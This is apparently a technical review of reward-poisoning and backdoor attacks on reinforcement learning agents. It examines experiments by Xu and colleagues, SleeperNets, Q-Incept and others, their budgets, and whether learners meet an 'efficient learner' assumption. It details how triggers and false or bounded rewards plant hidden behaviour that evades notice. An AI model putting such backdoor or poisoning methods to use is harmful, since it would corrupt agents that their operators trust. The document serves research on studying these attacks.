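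Existing data could show how much the failure rate depends on the reward function alone. The Control Suite has groups of tasks that share the same body and physics but have different rewards, such as making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run. Tanaka and Mahmood have published their code and data, with 100 runs per task, so others could compare failure rates within each group. They note that some TD-MPC2 runs fail on a version of the pole-balancing task with sparse rewards. If failure rates differ widely within these groups, a value of p from clean training is a poor guide to the value under attack.

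## Experiments with untargeted poisoning

Xu and colleagues tested action evasion and action inducing on eight tasks: the six described at the start, Walker2d, and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link arm up to a given height. They trained agents with dueling DQN and double dueling DQN on the four tasks with discrete actions, and with DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on the four with continuous actions. They trained long enough for the agents to converge without an attack, and ran each experiment ten times.

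In the first version of the paper, from May 2022, Xu and colleagues say that they tested each task with the two algorithms that learned it most efficiently without an attack. This choice makes the efficient-learner assumption more likely to hold, so the experiments provide little evidence about algorithms that struggle with a task even when they are not attacked.

The researchers averaged the highest test score from each run, as they did for the clean baselines. An attack therefore looks successful only if the agent had no good policy at any test, including those after the attacker's budget ran out.

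### Three limits on the attacker

Xu and colleagues limited the total change within one episode to E, in addition to the budgets B and C. Their theorems don't include this limit. Whenever a penalty would break any of the limits, the attacker left the true reward unchanged.

They set B to several times the range of possible returns divided by the length of the longest possible episode. The multiple ranges from 3.3 in LunarLander to 6.7 in Swimmer. The last two columns of the table, derived from their settings, show how many full penalties E allows in an episode and how many it would take to bring the best possible return down to the worst.

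| Task | Training steps | B | E | Penalties allowed per episode | Penalties needed to cancel the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 4 | 800 | 200 | 300 |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 2.5 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 4 | 500 | 125 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 600,000 | 42 | 6,300 | 150 | 286 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 25 | 2,500 | 100 | 160 |
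| Walker2d | 600,000 | 25 | 2,500 | 100 | 200 |
| Swimmer | 600,000 | 0.8 | 80 | 100 | 150 |

Xu and colleagues say they keep E below the range of returns, but E is above the range in MountainCar and Acrobot. E is well below the range in all four continuous tasks, which matters for how their results fit the theory.

### Results in Hopper

As a control, the researchers used an attacker who changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times. They tried both bonuses and penalties and kept whichever did more damage. In most cases, the agent performed about as well under the control as without an attack, while action evasion and action inducing usually did much more harm. The most detailed results are for Hopper, where the unattacked agents averaged 3,496 with SAC and 3,502 with TD3.

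| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random corruption | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random corruption | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

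Action evasion has a sharp threshold. Corrupting 3,000 of the 600,000 steps reduced SAC's return by less than 5%, while corrupting 12,000 reduced it by 98%. TD3 collapsed with half as many corrupted steps.

Xu and colleagues also report the spread over the ten runs. They label it a variance, but the numbers are much more likely to be standard deviations. For SAC at 1%, the spread is 1,134 around an average of 2,220. If that were a variance, the standard deviation would be only 34, so all ten runs would have ended close together at a budget where the average is falling steeply. SAC's standard deviation would also be only 10 under the mildest random corruption, which is implausibly small for deep agents.

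If so, the runs at 1% varied greatly, and some agents were probably barely harmed. Even at 2%, where SAC averaged 55 with a spread of 113, one or two runs must have done far better than the rest, because Hopper returns rarely fall much below zero. For example, nine runs at 17 and one at 394 would give that average and spread.

Action inducing became weaker when the budget doubled from 1% to 2%. This is odd, because an attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors for SAC and 2.4 for TD3, so chance may explain it, but ten runs are too few to tell.

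### Random corruption and reward flipping

Random corruption serves as a control for the attacks and also tests the learner. In HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, random corruption doesn't change the best policy, so an efficient learner should still find it. But with 1% of steps corrupted, DDPG's return fell 29%, from 9,341 to 6,622, and TD3's fell 20%, from 9,610 to 7,694.

The false rewards may have made learning noisier, since a single change of 42 is several times the normal reward for a step. Differences between runs may also have contributed to the loss. Xu and colleagues report a DDPG policy with a return of 12,766 in their first version, well above the later clean average of 9,341. They give no spread for HalfCheetah, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the corruption.

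Xu and colleagues also tested the attack that reverses the sign of every reward. They placed no limit on B but let the attack corrupt only 1% of steps.

| Task and learner | No attack | Random corruption | Reward flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

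They conclude that reward flipping is inefficient, which is fair for an attacker with this budget, but the experiment doesn't test the attack's theoretical guarantee. An attacker who changes almost every reward uses up the 6,000 corrupted steps early in training, and the agent then learns from true rewards for nearly all of the remaining 594,000 steps.

### What the limits do to the theory

The theorems assume that the false reward depends only on the state and action. Under the limit on C, it also depends on how much of the budget the attacker has already used, because the learner receives the true reward once the budget runs out. The theorems therefore don't strictly cover the main experiments.

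The budget can run out quickly. If an agent in Hopper takes penalised actions on half its steps at first, a 2% budget lasts 24,000 steps, or 4% of training. The agent must have learned to avoid those actions by then for the attack to succeed. This could explain the sharp threshold between 1% and 2% for SAC.

An agent may also fail to recover after the budget runs out. DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse stored experience, so they can keep learning from old false rewards. An agent that has learned to avoid an action may also try it too rarely to discover that the penalty is gone. The Hopper results don't show whether the damage outlasted the budget or the budget never ran out. A record of when the attacker used its budget would show which happened.

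In Hopper, the limit on E means the attacker can take away at most 2,500 in reward per episode, so a policy with a true return of 3,500 still returns at least 1,000 under the false rewards. These two attacks only lower rewards, so a policy with a true return of 55 can't return more than 55 under the false ones. So even under the false rewards, hopping well and accepting the penalties was much better than what the agents learned.

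At the 2% budget, the average value gap in the environment the learners actually trained in was at least 940 for SAC and 980 for TD3, nearly a quarter of the listed range of returns. An efficient learner would have kept a true return of about 1,000 or more. Xu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their settings. Their most impressive results can't be examples of the theorem, because the attack succeeded only where the learner was much less efficient than the theorem assumes.

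A likely reason is that an untrained agent in Hopper falls over long before its hundredth penalty, so in its experience the penalties seem to have no limit. To find out that they stop, it would have to keep hopping for a long time while being penalised. It probably explores too poorly to do that, which helps the attacker, as in the 30-state chain.

By the same calculation for the other continuous tasks, a policy at the top of the listed range keeps a return of at least 5,700 in HalfCheetah, 2,500 in Walker2d and 40 in Swimmer, however often it breaks the attacker's rule. If an attack pushes the agent's true return well below these figures, the agent isn't efficient in the capped environment. But in MountainCar and Acrobot, E is large enough to make the best policy look worse than complete failure.

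Xu and colleagues varied E and found that it made little difference unless E was very small. But they tested this with dueling DQN in MountainCar and Acrobot, the two tasks where E exceeds the range of returns, so the result may not hold in the continuous tasks.

### Whether the penalty was large enough

The theorems also require the penalty Δ to be large enough, but Xu and colleagues did not compute how large for the continuous tasks. The first version of the paper gives a simpler sufficient condition for a learner that always finds the best policy. For action inducing, it is enough for Δ to exceed the range of returns divided by the number of penalised actions that every good policy takes. In Hopper, this means at least 160 penalised actions per episode (last column of the table above). A good policy might well take that many without a limit on E, but the limit caps the penalties at 100.

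The problem of a large radius described earlier may also affect action evasion in Hopper. At the radius used here, the attacker penalises every possible action whenever all three of the random policy's joint forces are within 0.15 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. If this happens in every state, the agent loses 25 on every step whatever it does. Ignoring the caps, its best response would be to fall over as soon as possible.

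This could produce very low returns, but it would use up the budget almost at once and leave the agent hundreds of thousands of steps to recover. The return of 55 therefore suggests that either the agent found unpenalised actions or the damage lasted. A record of the corrupted steps would help show which.

### Experiments without caps

Some smaller experiments removed the limits on C and E, so the agents trained in a fixed poisoned environment, as the theorems require. As Δ increased, the attacks became stronger and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were finding near-optimal policies among those the attacker left unpenalised.

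The levelling-off fits the theory, but a value gap that grows with the penalty could also produce it. In that case, the levelling-off would occur at a higher true return than that of the best unpenalised policy, so researchers would need to know that policy's true return to distinguish the two explanations.

Other results without caps also agree with the theory:

- In Hopper with TD3, a larger radius made action evasion stronger and action inducing weaker. A larger radius leaves fewer unpenalised policies under action evasion and more under action inducing.
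- In Acrobot, random bonuses harmed dueling DQN but random penalties did not. The true reward is −1 per step until the arm reaches its target, so an average bonus above 1 per step makes it better never to finish.
- In CartPole, an attack that added a bonus for following a random policy had no effect at any size. An agent that keeps the pole up for longer also collects more bonuses.

The Acrobot result depends on removing the caps. With B = 4, as in the main experiments, even a 20% budget gives an average bonus of only 0.8 per step, so finishing quickly remains the best policy.

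A log of how many steps the attacker corrupted in each epoch is the most direct check on the efficient-learner assumption. The number fell towards zero under both attacks, which means the agents learned to avoid the penalised actions. With action inducing, the attacker penalises every action except one, so the log comes close to measuring the action gap δ. With action evasion, it doesn't measure how well the agent chose among the remaining actions.

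However, the log covers only MountainCar, and the penalty was 10 rather than the 2.5 of the main experiments. On the earlier rough calculation for action evasion, a good policy at Δ = 2.5 still had a higher return, after penalties, than the −200 for never reaching the top. At Δ = 10, its return would fall to about −433. The log therefore shows that agents avoid penalised actions when the penalties outweigh the benefit of reaching the top, but it does not show what they did in the main experiments. There is no such log for any continuous task, where the action gap is hardest to estimate.

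### The failure in LunarLander

The attacks had little effect on dueling DQN in LunarLander, where Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption about the learner may not hold. In the first version of the paper, action evasion fails in LunarLander against double dueling DQN instead. That version also lists two failures of action inducing, against PPO in Swimmer and double dueling DQN in Acrobot.

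Inefficiency alone is a weak explanation for the attack's failure, because an agent that learns inefficiently usually lands badly. The attack fails only if the agent learns the true task well but responds poorly to the penalties. Without an attack, the best policies had returns of 202 for dueling DQN and 154 for double dueling DQN, against a listed maximum of 200, so both algorithms could learn the task from true rewards.

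There are at least three other explanations. First, action evasion forbids only one of the four actions in each state, so the agent may have found another way to land. This is especially plausible because Xu and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the attacker's random policy, and such a network may prefer the same action over large regions of the state space. Forbidding one side engine nearly everywhere would hinder the agent less than forbidding a new random action in every state.

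The penalty may also have been too small. If a landing takes 200 steps and has a true return of 200, a penalty of 4 on a quarter of the steps lowers its return to 0 under the false rewards, which is still better than a crash with a negative return. Finally, the budget may have run out before the agent settled, so that it then learned from true rewards.

In the first version, action evasion succeeded in every case, including LunarLander with double dueling DQN, when the attacker penalised the actions of a well-trained policy instead of a random one. The learner and the size of each penalty were the same, so double dueling DQN is unlikely to be generally unresponsive to penalties. But a good agent matches a well-trained policy far more often than a random one, so this attack both discourages more good landings and imposes a larger total penalty. The result therefore doesn't show which of these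 two effects was missing from the random-policy attack.

Researchers could separate the explanations by removing the caps and recording the penalised actions:

| Explanation | Late in training under the original caps | With no caps and a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found another way to land | Few penalised actions, good landings | Still lands well |
| The penalty was too small | Many penalised actions, good landings | Performance falls |
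| The budget ran out | Good landings only after corruption stops | Performance falls |
| The learner is inefficient | A known policy does better under the false rewards | Hard to predict |

The comparison needed for the last row is fairly easy to make. Researchers could take the policies that agents learned without an attack, add up their rewards with the penalties included, and compare these totals with the total for the policy learned under attack. If a clean policy scores much higher, the attacked agent has a large value gap. If none does, the agent may still be inefficient, because an untested policy could score higher.

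The Acrobot failure may be related to δ. In Acrobot and MountainCar, action inducing did better against dueling DQN, while the bonus attack did better against double dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that double dueling DQN explores inferior actions more. Such an agent would receive more penalties and use up the budget sooner, as the theory predicts for a learner with a larger action gap. They did not measure how often either agent took inferior actions.

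### Comparison with an attack that predicts the learner

In the VA2C-P attack from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, the attacker imitates the agent's learning algorithm and predicts the agent's next policy with and without false rewards. It then uses its budget on the updates where false rewards make the most difference. The attacker must know the algorithm but need not assume that it learns efficiently.

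The theory behind VA2C-P bounds the harm from one update when the false rewards are too small to change the next policy by more than a given amount, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. For example, if the probabilities of the agent's actions shift by at most 0.01 in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the loss is at most about six times the largest advantage of any action. The attack also looks only one update ahead, so it may push the agent towards a state that later leads to high rewards. In some of the paper's experiments, random poisoning even helped the learner.

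Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Swimmer with PPO, using the code and budget rules of VA2C-P. They ran the version with access to the algorithm but not the network's weights.

| Attack | Average reward per episode over all of training |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, moderately good policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

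Action evasion with a random policy halved the reward, while VA2C-P reduced it by 15%. The random-policy attack took 136 seconds of computation for the 600 episodes, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P. The attacks in the last two rows require a trained policy, which a black-box attacker wouldn't have.

Both attacks had a generous budget, which allowed a root-mean-square change of 1 per step, about 33 times the unattacked agent's average reward per step. The comparison also covers only one algorithm on one task. But action evasion did considerable damage even though PPO learned poorly in this code without an attack. An untargeted attack can therefore work against a learner that is far from efficient, although the theorem can't be used to predict how well.

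## Experiments with targeted poisoning

Targeted attacks are a stricter test of the theory, because just making the agent learn badly doesn't count as success. Xu and Singh's adaptive target attack applies a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action. They tested it mainly on two tasks. In their 2023 version, they trained double dueling DQN on MountainCar for 240,000 steps and TD3 on HalfCheetah for 600,000, long enough for both agents to collect high rewards without an attack. They ran each experiment ten times.

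The experiments used random, medium and expert target policies. The expert was the best policy that an efficient algorithm could learn, and the medium policy performed about halfway between the expert and random policies. In HalfCheetah, the expert had a return of 12,766 and the medium policy 5,947. An attacker might choose a good policy as the target because of one particular thing it does. In every task, the medium and expert targets came from a different algorithm than the one under attack, so the agents weren't relearning their usual solutions.

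### Distance to the target

In MountainCar and HalfCheetah, the average distance to the target actions over all of training was small for all three kinds of target once Δ was large enough. Xu and Singh give exact figures for four other tasks, with no limit on the total change to the rewards. Each cell shows the distance without an attack, then under attack.

| Task, learner and penalty size | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
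|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN, Δ = 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN, Δ = 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG, Δ = 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC, Δ = 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack moved the agents towards the target in all 12 cases, which is good evidence that it works across several algorithms. How closely the agents copied the target varied a lot. In Acrobot with a random target, the agent chose a different action on only 2% of steps. In Walker2d with a medium target, the distance was 0.33. If the error was spread evenly over the joints, each force was off by about 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, an agent that applied no force would be at most 0.5 from any target.

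Random targets were the easiest to teach in every task. A randomly generated policy may choose much the same action in most states, while an expert has to switch actions at the right moments. Exploration can't explain the difference. In Acrobot, the total distance with a random target was only about 0.02, so exploration accounts for at most about that much. Most of the 0.09 distance with the expert target must therefore come from actions the agent chose because it estimated them to be best.

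Xu and Singh also report how much the attacker changed the rewards, but this isn't separate evidence, because the average change per step is always Δ times the average distance. A larger Δ can bring the agent closer to the target and still increase the total change to the rewards, because the attacker changes the reward more for each remaining error.

### How efficient the attacked agents were

If the target policy is optimal in the poisoned environment, the distance to the target is also the distance to the optimal action, so the figures in the table measure the action gap δ and the failure probability p together.

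This is clearest for the CartPole expert. Its return is 500, the maximum, and the attack can only lower rewards, so no other policy can beat it in the poisoned environment, whatever the value of Δ. Yet the agents departed from it on 24% of steps, where random actions would depart on 50%. If no runs failed, δ was at least 0.24. If δ was only 0.05, p was at least 0.2. Neither value is much less than 1, although some of the departures may have happened in states the expert never reaches, where its actions need not be good.

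The agents also performed badly when measured by the poisoned rewards. CartPole gives a true reward of 1 per step, and the penalties averaged 1.2, so the average poisoned return over training was slightly negative, whereas the target policy would have earned 500. The confidence interval on the penalties is ±0.5 per step, but even at its low end the average return would be at most 150. In Walker2d, the penalties for the expert target averaged 9 per step, while the best walker in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments earned a true reward of about 7. The average poisoned return must therefore have been negative there too, compared with 4,622 for the target.

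These are averages over all of training, so the agents may have ended much closer to the target and could still satisfy the value clause. But the targeted bound uses the action clause, and with δ + p at 0.24 or 0.30, the bound guarantees much less than one would expect for an "efficient" learner.

Even without an attack, Dueling DQN disagreed with the CartPole expert on 44% of steps, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement must come from early training and part from ties between equally good moves, so the 44% figure is a poor measure of how well the agent learned.

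### Penalties that are too small

When Δ was very small, the distance was sometimes about the same as without an attack. Xu and Singh attribute this to the target no longer being optimal in the poisoned environment. If so, the result isn't evidence that the learner was inefficient, because an efficient agent should ignore a suboptimal target. The attack's failure is consistent with the lower threshold that Zhang and colleagues proved for finite environments.

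Suppose the random target policy in MountainCar never reaches the top and so has a return of −200. A good policy needs about 101 steps, and because there are three actions, it differs from a random target on about 67 of them. Its poisoned return is −101 − 67Δ, which is better than −200 if Δ is below about 1.5. With Δ = 1, an efficient agent therefore climbs the hill and the attack fails.

The explanation doesn't work for a target that is already optimal, like the CartPole expert, because any positive penalty leaves it optimal. The size of the penalty only changes how much the agent loses by deviating from the target. With Δ = 0.01, an agent that keeps the pole up but disagrees with the expert on half of its 500 moves loses only 2.5 in return. Its value gap is just 0.5% of the range, but its action gap is 0.5, which is no better than choosing between CartPole's two actions at random.

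Testing small penalties on both random and optimal targets would therefore help separate the two causes. If the attack fails only with the random target, that target has probably stopped being optimal. If it fails with both, the penalty is too weak for the agent to learn from.

### Other attacks under the same budget

Xu and Singh compared their attack with two simpler ones. The greedy attack, which also adds a bonus of Δ for every target action, brought agents about as close to the target as theirs did when the budget was unlimited, but it changed the rewards far more.

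The bonus can also make the target policy suboptimal. With Δ = 3 in MountainCar, each target action brings a net reward of 2 and every other action −4. The expert reaches the top in 101 steps and earns 202. An agent that copies the expert but makes enough wrong moves to miss the top can continue for 200 steps, and it earns more than 202 even with 32 wrong moves. An efficient learner could therefore learn to prolong the episode instead of following the target policy.

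The neighbourhood attack, for continuous actions, subtracts the full Δ from the reward whenever the action is more than a radius r from the target. It changed the rewards more than the adaptive target attack and left agents farther from the target. Xu and Singh tried radii equal to and twice "the radius of the action space". Taken literally, the larger radius would exempt every action from the penalty, so they must mean something else. If they mean the range of a single joint, the radii are about 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. Both leave a large unpenalised region around the target. A smaller radius might have worked better, or it might have made the region too hard for the agent to find.

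The targeted experiments also included a test of the black-box attack against PPO on Swimmer, using the VA2C-P attack's code. The targets were as simple as possible, with the same action in every state. The black-box attack and VA2C-P did about equally well, although VA2C-P had access to the learner and took about 50 times as long to run. In the untargeted comparison on the same task, the black-box attack had done much better than VA2C-P.

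### After the budget runs out

In a second set of experiments, the attacker had to stop once the total change to the rewards reached a fixed budget. The largest budgets allowed an average change of 0.3 per step in MountainCar, with Δ = 3, and 7.5 in HalfCheetah, with Δ = 50. The greedy attack changes every reward by 3, so it used up the MountainCar budget after 24,000 of the 240,000 steps. The adaptive target attack can last for all of training if the agent's average distance stays below 0.10 in MountainCar or 0.15 in HalfCheetah. If a HalfCheetah agent stayed at a distance of 0.5, the budget would last for 30% of training.

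The adaptive target attack still kept the average distance low unless the budget was too small. In the training logs for the largest budgets, the distance fell quickly, stayed low for a long time and rose only slowly near the end, never reaching the level of an unattacked agent. Under the two simpler attacks, the distance rose earlier and faster, and sometimes went above that level.

Xu and Singh attribute the slow recovery to the agent's exploration, since by then it rarely tries the actions that are no longer penalized. This is plausible, but it means that the attack benefits from a learner that is slow to adapt. Once the poisoning stops, an efficient learner with enough time left would return to the best policy under the true rewards. The lasting damage is therefore an experimental finding without a theoretical guarantee.

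### Whether success confirms the assumption

When the attack has no budget limit, the agents' actions in HalfCheetah and MountainCar move steadily closer to the target during training. Xu and Singh take this to verify their assumptions that the algorithm is efficient and that the poisoned environment is learnable. For medium and expert targets, however, the distance also falls without an attack, which they attribute to similarities between good policies. A fall in distance therefore supports the assumptions only to the extent that it is larger than the fall without an attack.

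Even a large fall doesn't require an efficient learner. In MountainCar every true reward is −1, so an agent that maximises only the next reward has no reason to prefer any action and never learns to climb the hill. If the attacker penalises departures from the expert policy, each wrong move brings an immediate loss. The agent can then learn the right action in one state after another until it climbs the hill, and the attack succeeds completely.

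The attack can work even if the learner is not efficient in general. Its success therefore supports only the narrow form of the assumption, that the agent learns well in this particular poisoned environment.

In a direct test, researchers would first check that no known policy beats the target under the poisoned rewards, as in the comparison suggested for LunarLander. They would then record the distance to the target separately for each run, which gives pairs of values for δ and p.

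Comparing these values with the bound in the same runs would show little, because when the target is optimal, the distance to the target and the action gap are the same quantity and the bound holds automatically. A useful test has to measure the values in some runs and use them to predict the results of others. The published figures suggest that values measured for one target don't predict the results for another. For SAC in Walker2d, the random target gives δ + p of about 0.10, but the distance for the expert target was three times as large. An attacker who had measured the learner on the random target would have badly underestimated both the error and the cost for the expert target.

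Other targeted attacks change more than the rewards. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker also alters the state that follows each action, and an agent in a maze learns the target policy. Backdoor attacks provide much more evidence about targeted poisoning.

### Backdoor attacks

A backdoored agent behaves normally until its observation contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and then takes an action the attacker chose. In *SleeperNets*, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations and changes their rewards. The false rewards make the chosen action optimal in triggered states. *SleeperNets* proves that they leave the optimal policies for ordinary states unchanged, so the victim sees an agent that performs well.

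The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the value of the agent's current policy. The practical attack has to estimate this value from completed episodes. The false rewards depend on the current policy, so they change as the agent learns, and the efficient-learner assumption for fixed environments doesn't strictly apply. But the agent's problem is very easy and requires no long-term planning, because the false reward cancels the effect of everything that happens later, leaving a payoff of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and 0 for any other.

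This may be why the attack worked well with PPO, which had trouble with many ordinary tasks in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments. The attack's average success rate was 100% in all six environments, including two Atari games, driving and simulated trading. The success rates of two earlier backdoor attacks ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%. The attacked agent's normal performance was at least 96.5% of an unattacked agent's.

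Each result is an average over three runs, at the better of two settings for the size of the false rewards. With three successes out of three, the failure probability could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If all 18 runs had the same failure probability, the upper limit would be about 15%. The results are impressive, but they don't show that p is negligible in any one environment.

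### Backdoors with bounded rewards

SleeperNets may need false rewards far outside the normal range, which a victim could notice or clip. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives an example in which all rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker's chosen action ends the episode, while the alternative leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the alternative is worth 99, but the attacker can offer at most 1 for the chosen action. An efficient learner will take the alternative, so the attack fails for the same reason as a targeted attack with too small a penalty.

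Their own attack, Q-Incept, also falsifies the record of the agent's actions, so that the action the attacker wants seems to have led to good outcomes. They prove that this can make that action optimal in every triggered state while keeping rewards within the normal range. Like the earlier paper, they assume that the trained agent will find the optimal policy, because deep reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to converge towards one.

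The experiments tested both attacks with bounded rewards against PPO, with five runs per setting. The lower and higher rates are the shares of training steps on which the attacker could insert the trigger. These rates range from 0.05% to 10%, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Q-Incept, lower rate | Q-Incept, higher rate | SleeperNets, lower rate | SleeperNets, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
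| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% | 20% | 56% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 100% | 84% | 87% |
| Frogger | 90% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| Pacman | 60% | 100% | 43% | 11% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 31% | 93% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Highway Merge | 53% | 62% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

SleeperNets had reached 100% in Highway Merge with unbounded rewards, so the collapse there doesn't mean PPO can't learn a backdoor. In Frogger and Pacman, SleeperNets did worse when it poisoned more of the data, possibly because the agent saw more triggered states and could learn that the target action was bad. If so, efficient learning protected the agent, because the attack hadn't made the target action optimal.

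Q-Incept's shortfalls are harder to interpret, since the chosen action should be optimal according to its proof. The practical attack only approximates the environment in the proof, using its own estimates of how good each action is, and this approximation may cause the shortfalls. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Highway Merge is difficult because the attacker can't give negative rewards, crashes end the episode at once, and agents converge very quickly. An agent that converges early may stop trying the chosen action before it has learned the behavior the attacker wants.

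The results also varied greatly between runs. For Q-Incept in Pacman at the lower rate, the average was 60%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. With five runs, a spread that large means some agents learned the backdoor almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The theorem doesn't include a failure probability, but in this case p was clearly not small.

### Attacks from a simulator and tests on a robot

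*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack by the developer of a simulator, who can neither change nor see the rewards. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator executes random actions for a while, which usually lowers the agent's return. The proof again concerns the optimal policy of a poisoned environment. It requires that some policy do better than acting at random, which is a condition on the task, not on the learner. The paper considers attacks on PPO, TD3 and DQN, and reports that its attack does at least as well as earlier ones that control the rewards.

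Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained navigation agents in a simulator and then tested them on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. SleeperNets made the robot carry out the chosen behaviour in 21.3% of trials with PPO and 11.9% with TRPO, a related, older algorithm. Huang and colleagues' own attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials with PPO and 76.3% with TRPO. Robots with the SleeperNets backdoor still reached their goal in about 88% of trials without the trigger.

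The attack failed in practice, but this result is not a clean test of its proof. The attacker in this study can alter camera images but not the reward function. If that restriction also applied to SleeperNets, the tested version lacked the false rewards that make the chosen action optimal. The robot's actions were also continuous, whereas the proof assumes that the agent is rewarded for exactly matching a single action. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to varying sensor readings, which mean that the same patch never comes with quite the same observation. If they are right, an agent could have learned the backdoor perfectly in the simulator and then failed to recognise the trigger on a real floor. Testing the same trained policies with the trigger in the simulator would show whether the learning or the recognition failed.

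## Learners that do not optimise the reward they are given

The agents in the poisoning experiments tried to maximise their rewards and sometimes fell short. Other learners fail to maximise the reward they are given for more systematic reasons. An offline algorithm avoids actions missing from its dataset, even when their estimated reward is higher. A defended agent is designed to give less weight to the rewards it receives. A language model's earlier training can affect its behaviour more than the reward does.

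### Efficiency on a fixed dataset

An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens. If the dataset has few examples of an action, any estimate of its value is partly guesswork, and an agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overestimated. Most modern offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic. They lower their estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

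A pessimistic agent may miss the best policy in the environment. In their 2024 paper on offline attacks, Xu and colleagues therefore compare the learned policy π₀ only with the class of policies that the dataset supports, Π_μ:

V(π₀) ≥ max V(π) − ε, with the maximum taken over π in Π_μ

V is the expected discounted return, and ε is the value gap (δ in the paper's notation). This clause is the same as the online value clause, except that it covers fewer competing policies. The attacker edits the dataset before training starts, so B and C depend only on the edits. The learner can't increase either one by taking many wrong actions, so the definition needs no action clause.

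The wording only requires that some class of supported policies exists for each algorithm, so a class containing only the learned policy would satisfy it with no gap. For the attack to have a guarantee, the class must be fixed in advance and include both good and bad policies. The guarantee then works much as it does online. The attack keeps the true return below a level V if some supported policy with true return below V beats every supported policy at or above V by more than ε under the false rewards.

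### The policy contrast attack

*COPA* (2022) still listed poisoning offline data without knowing the learner's algorithm as an open problem. Xu and colleagues address it with the policy contrast attack, which makes a bad policy look good and several good policies look bad. The attack raises the rewards of actions close to the bad policy's and lowers those of actions close to the good policies'. The attacker finds these policies by training its own offline agent, with the rewards reversed for the bad one. It therefore needs the whole dataset and an efficient learner of its own.

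In the main experiments, B was twice the largest absolute reward in the dataset, and C, the total change, was the amount needed to reverse the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. The datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline collection, where a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data come from one moderately good policy, "medium-replay" data from the whole training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data from a medium and an expert policy. TD3-BC, IQL and CQL are common offline algorithms.

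| Dataset and learner | No attack | Policy contrast | Random 30% reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
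| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.7 |

The attack reduced the average score from 81 to 55. CQL had both the smallest loss, 11% on Walker2d medium, and the largest, 64% on Hopper medium-replay, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine the damage. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, an attack adapted from the online work and built around a random policy was stronger, bringing IQL down to 1.7.

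Xu and colleagues also tested TD3-BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC on the same poisoned Hopper medium-expert data. The attack harmed all four, but AWAC much less than the others, which they take as a sign of robustness. AWAC may simply respond less to rewards, in which case it would also be slower to benefit from correct ones. Scoring the four learned policies under the false rewards would show whether AWAC had a larger value gap than the others.

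Random reversal is a useful check on the assumption because, like random corruption online, it shouldn't mislead an efficient learner. With 30% of the rewards reversed, the average reward for each action falls to 40% of its true value, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Five of the six learners lost little performance. CQL's fall from 85 to 25 on Hopper medium-replay is hard to reconcile with a small value gap, and probably happened because the learner couldn't average out the noise.

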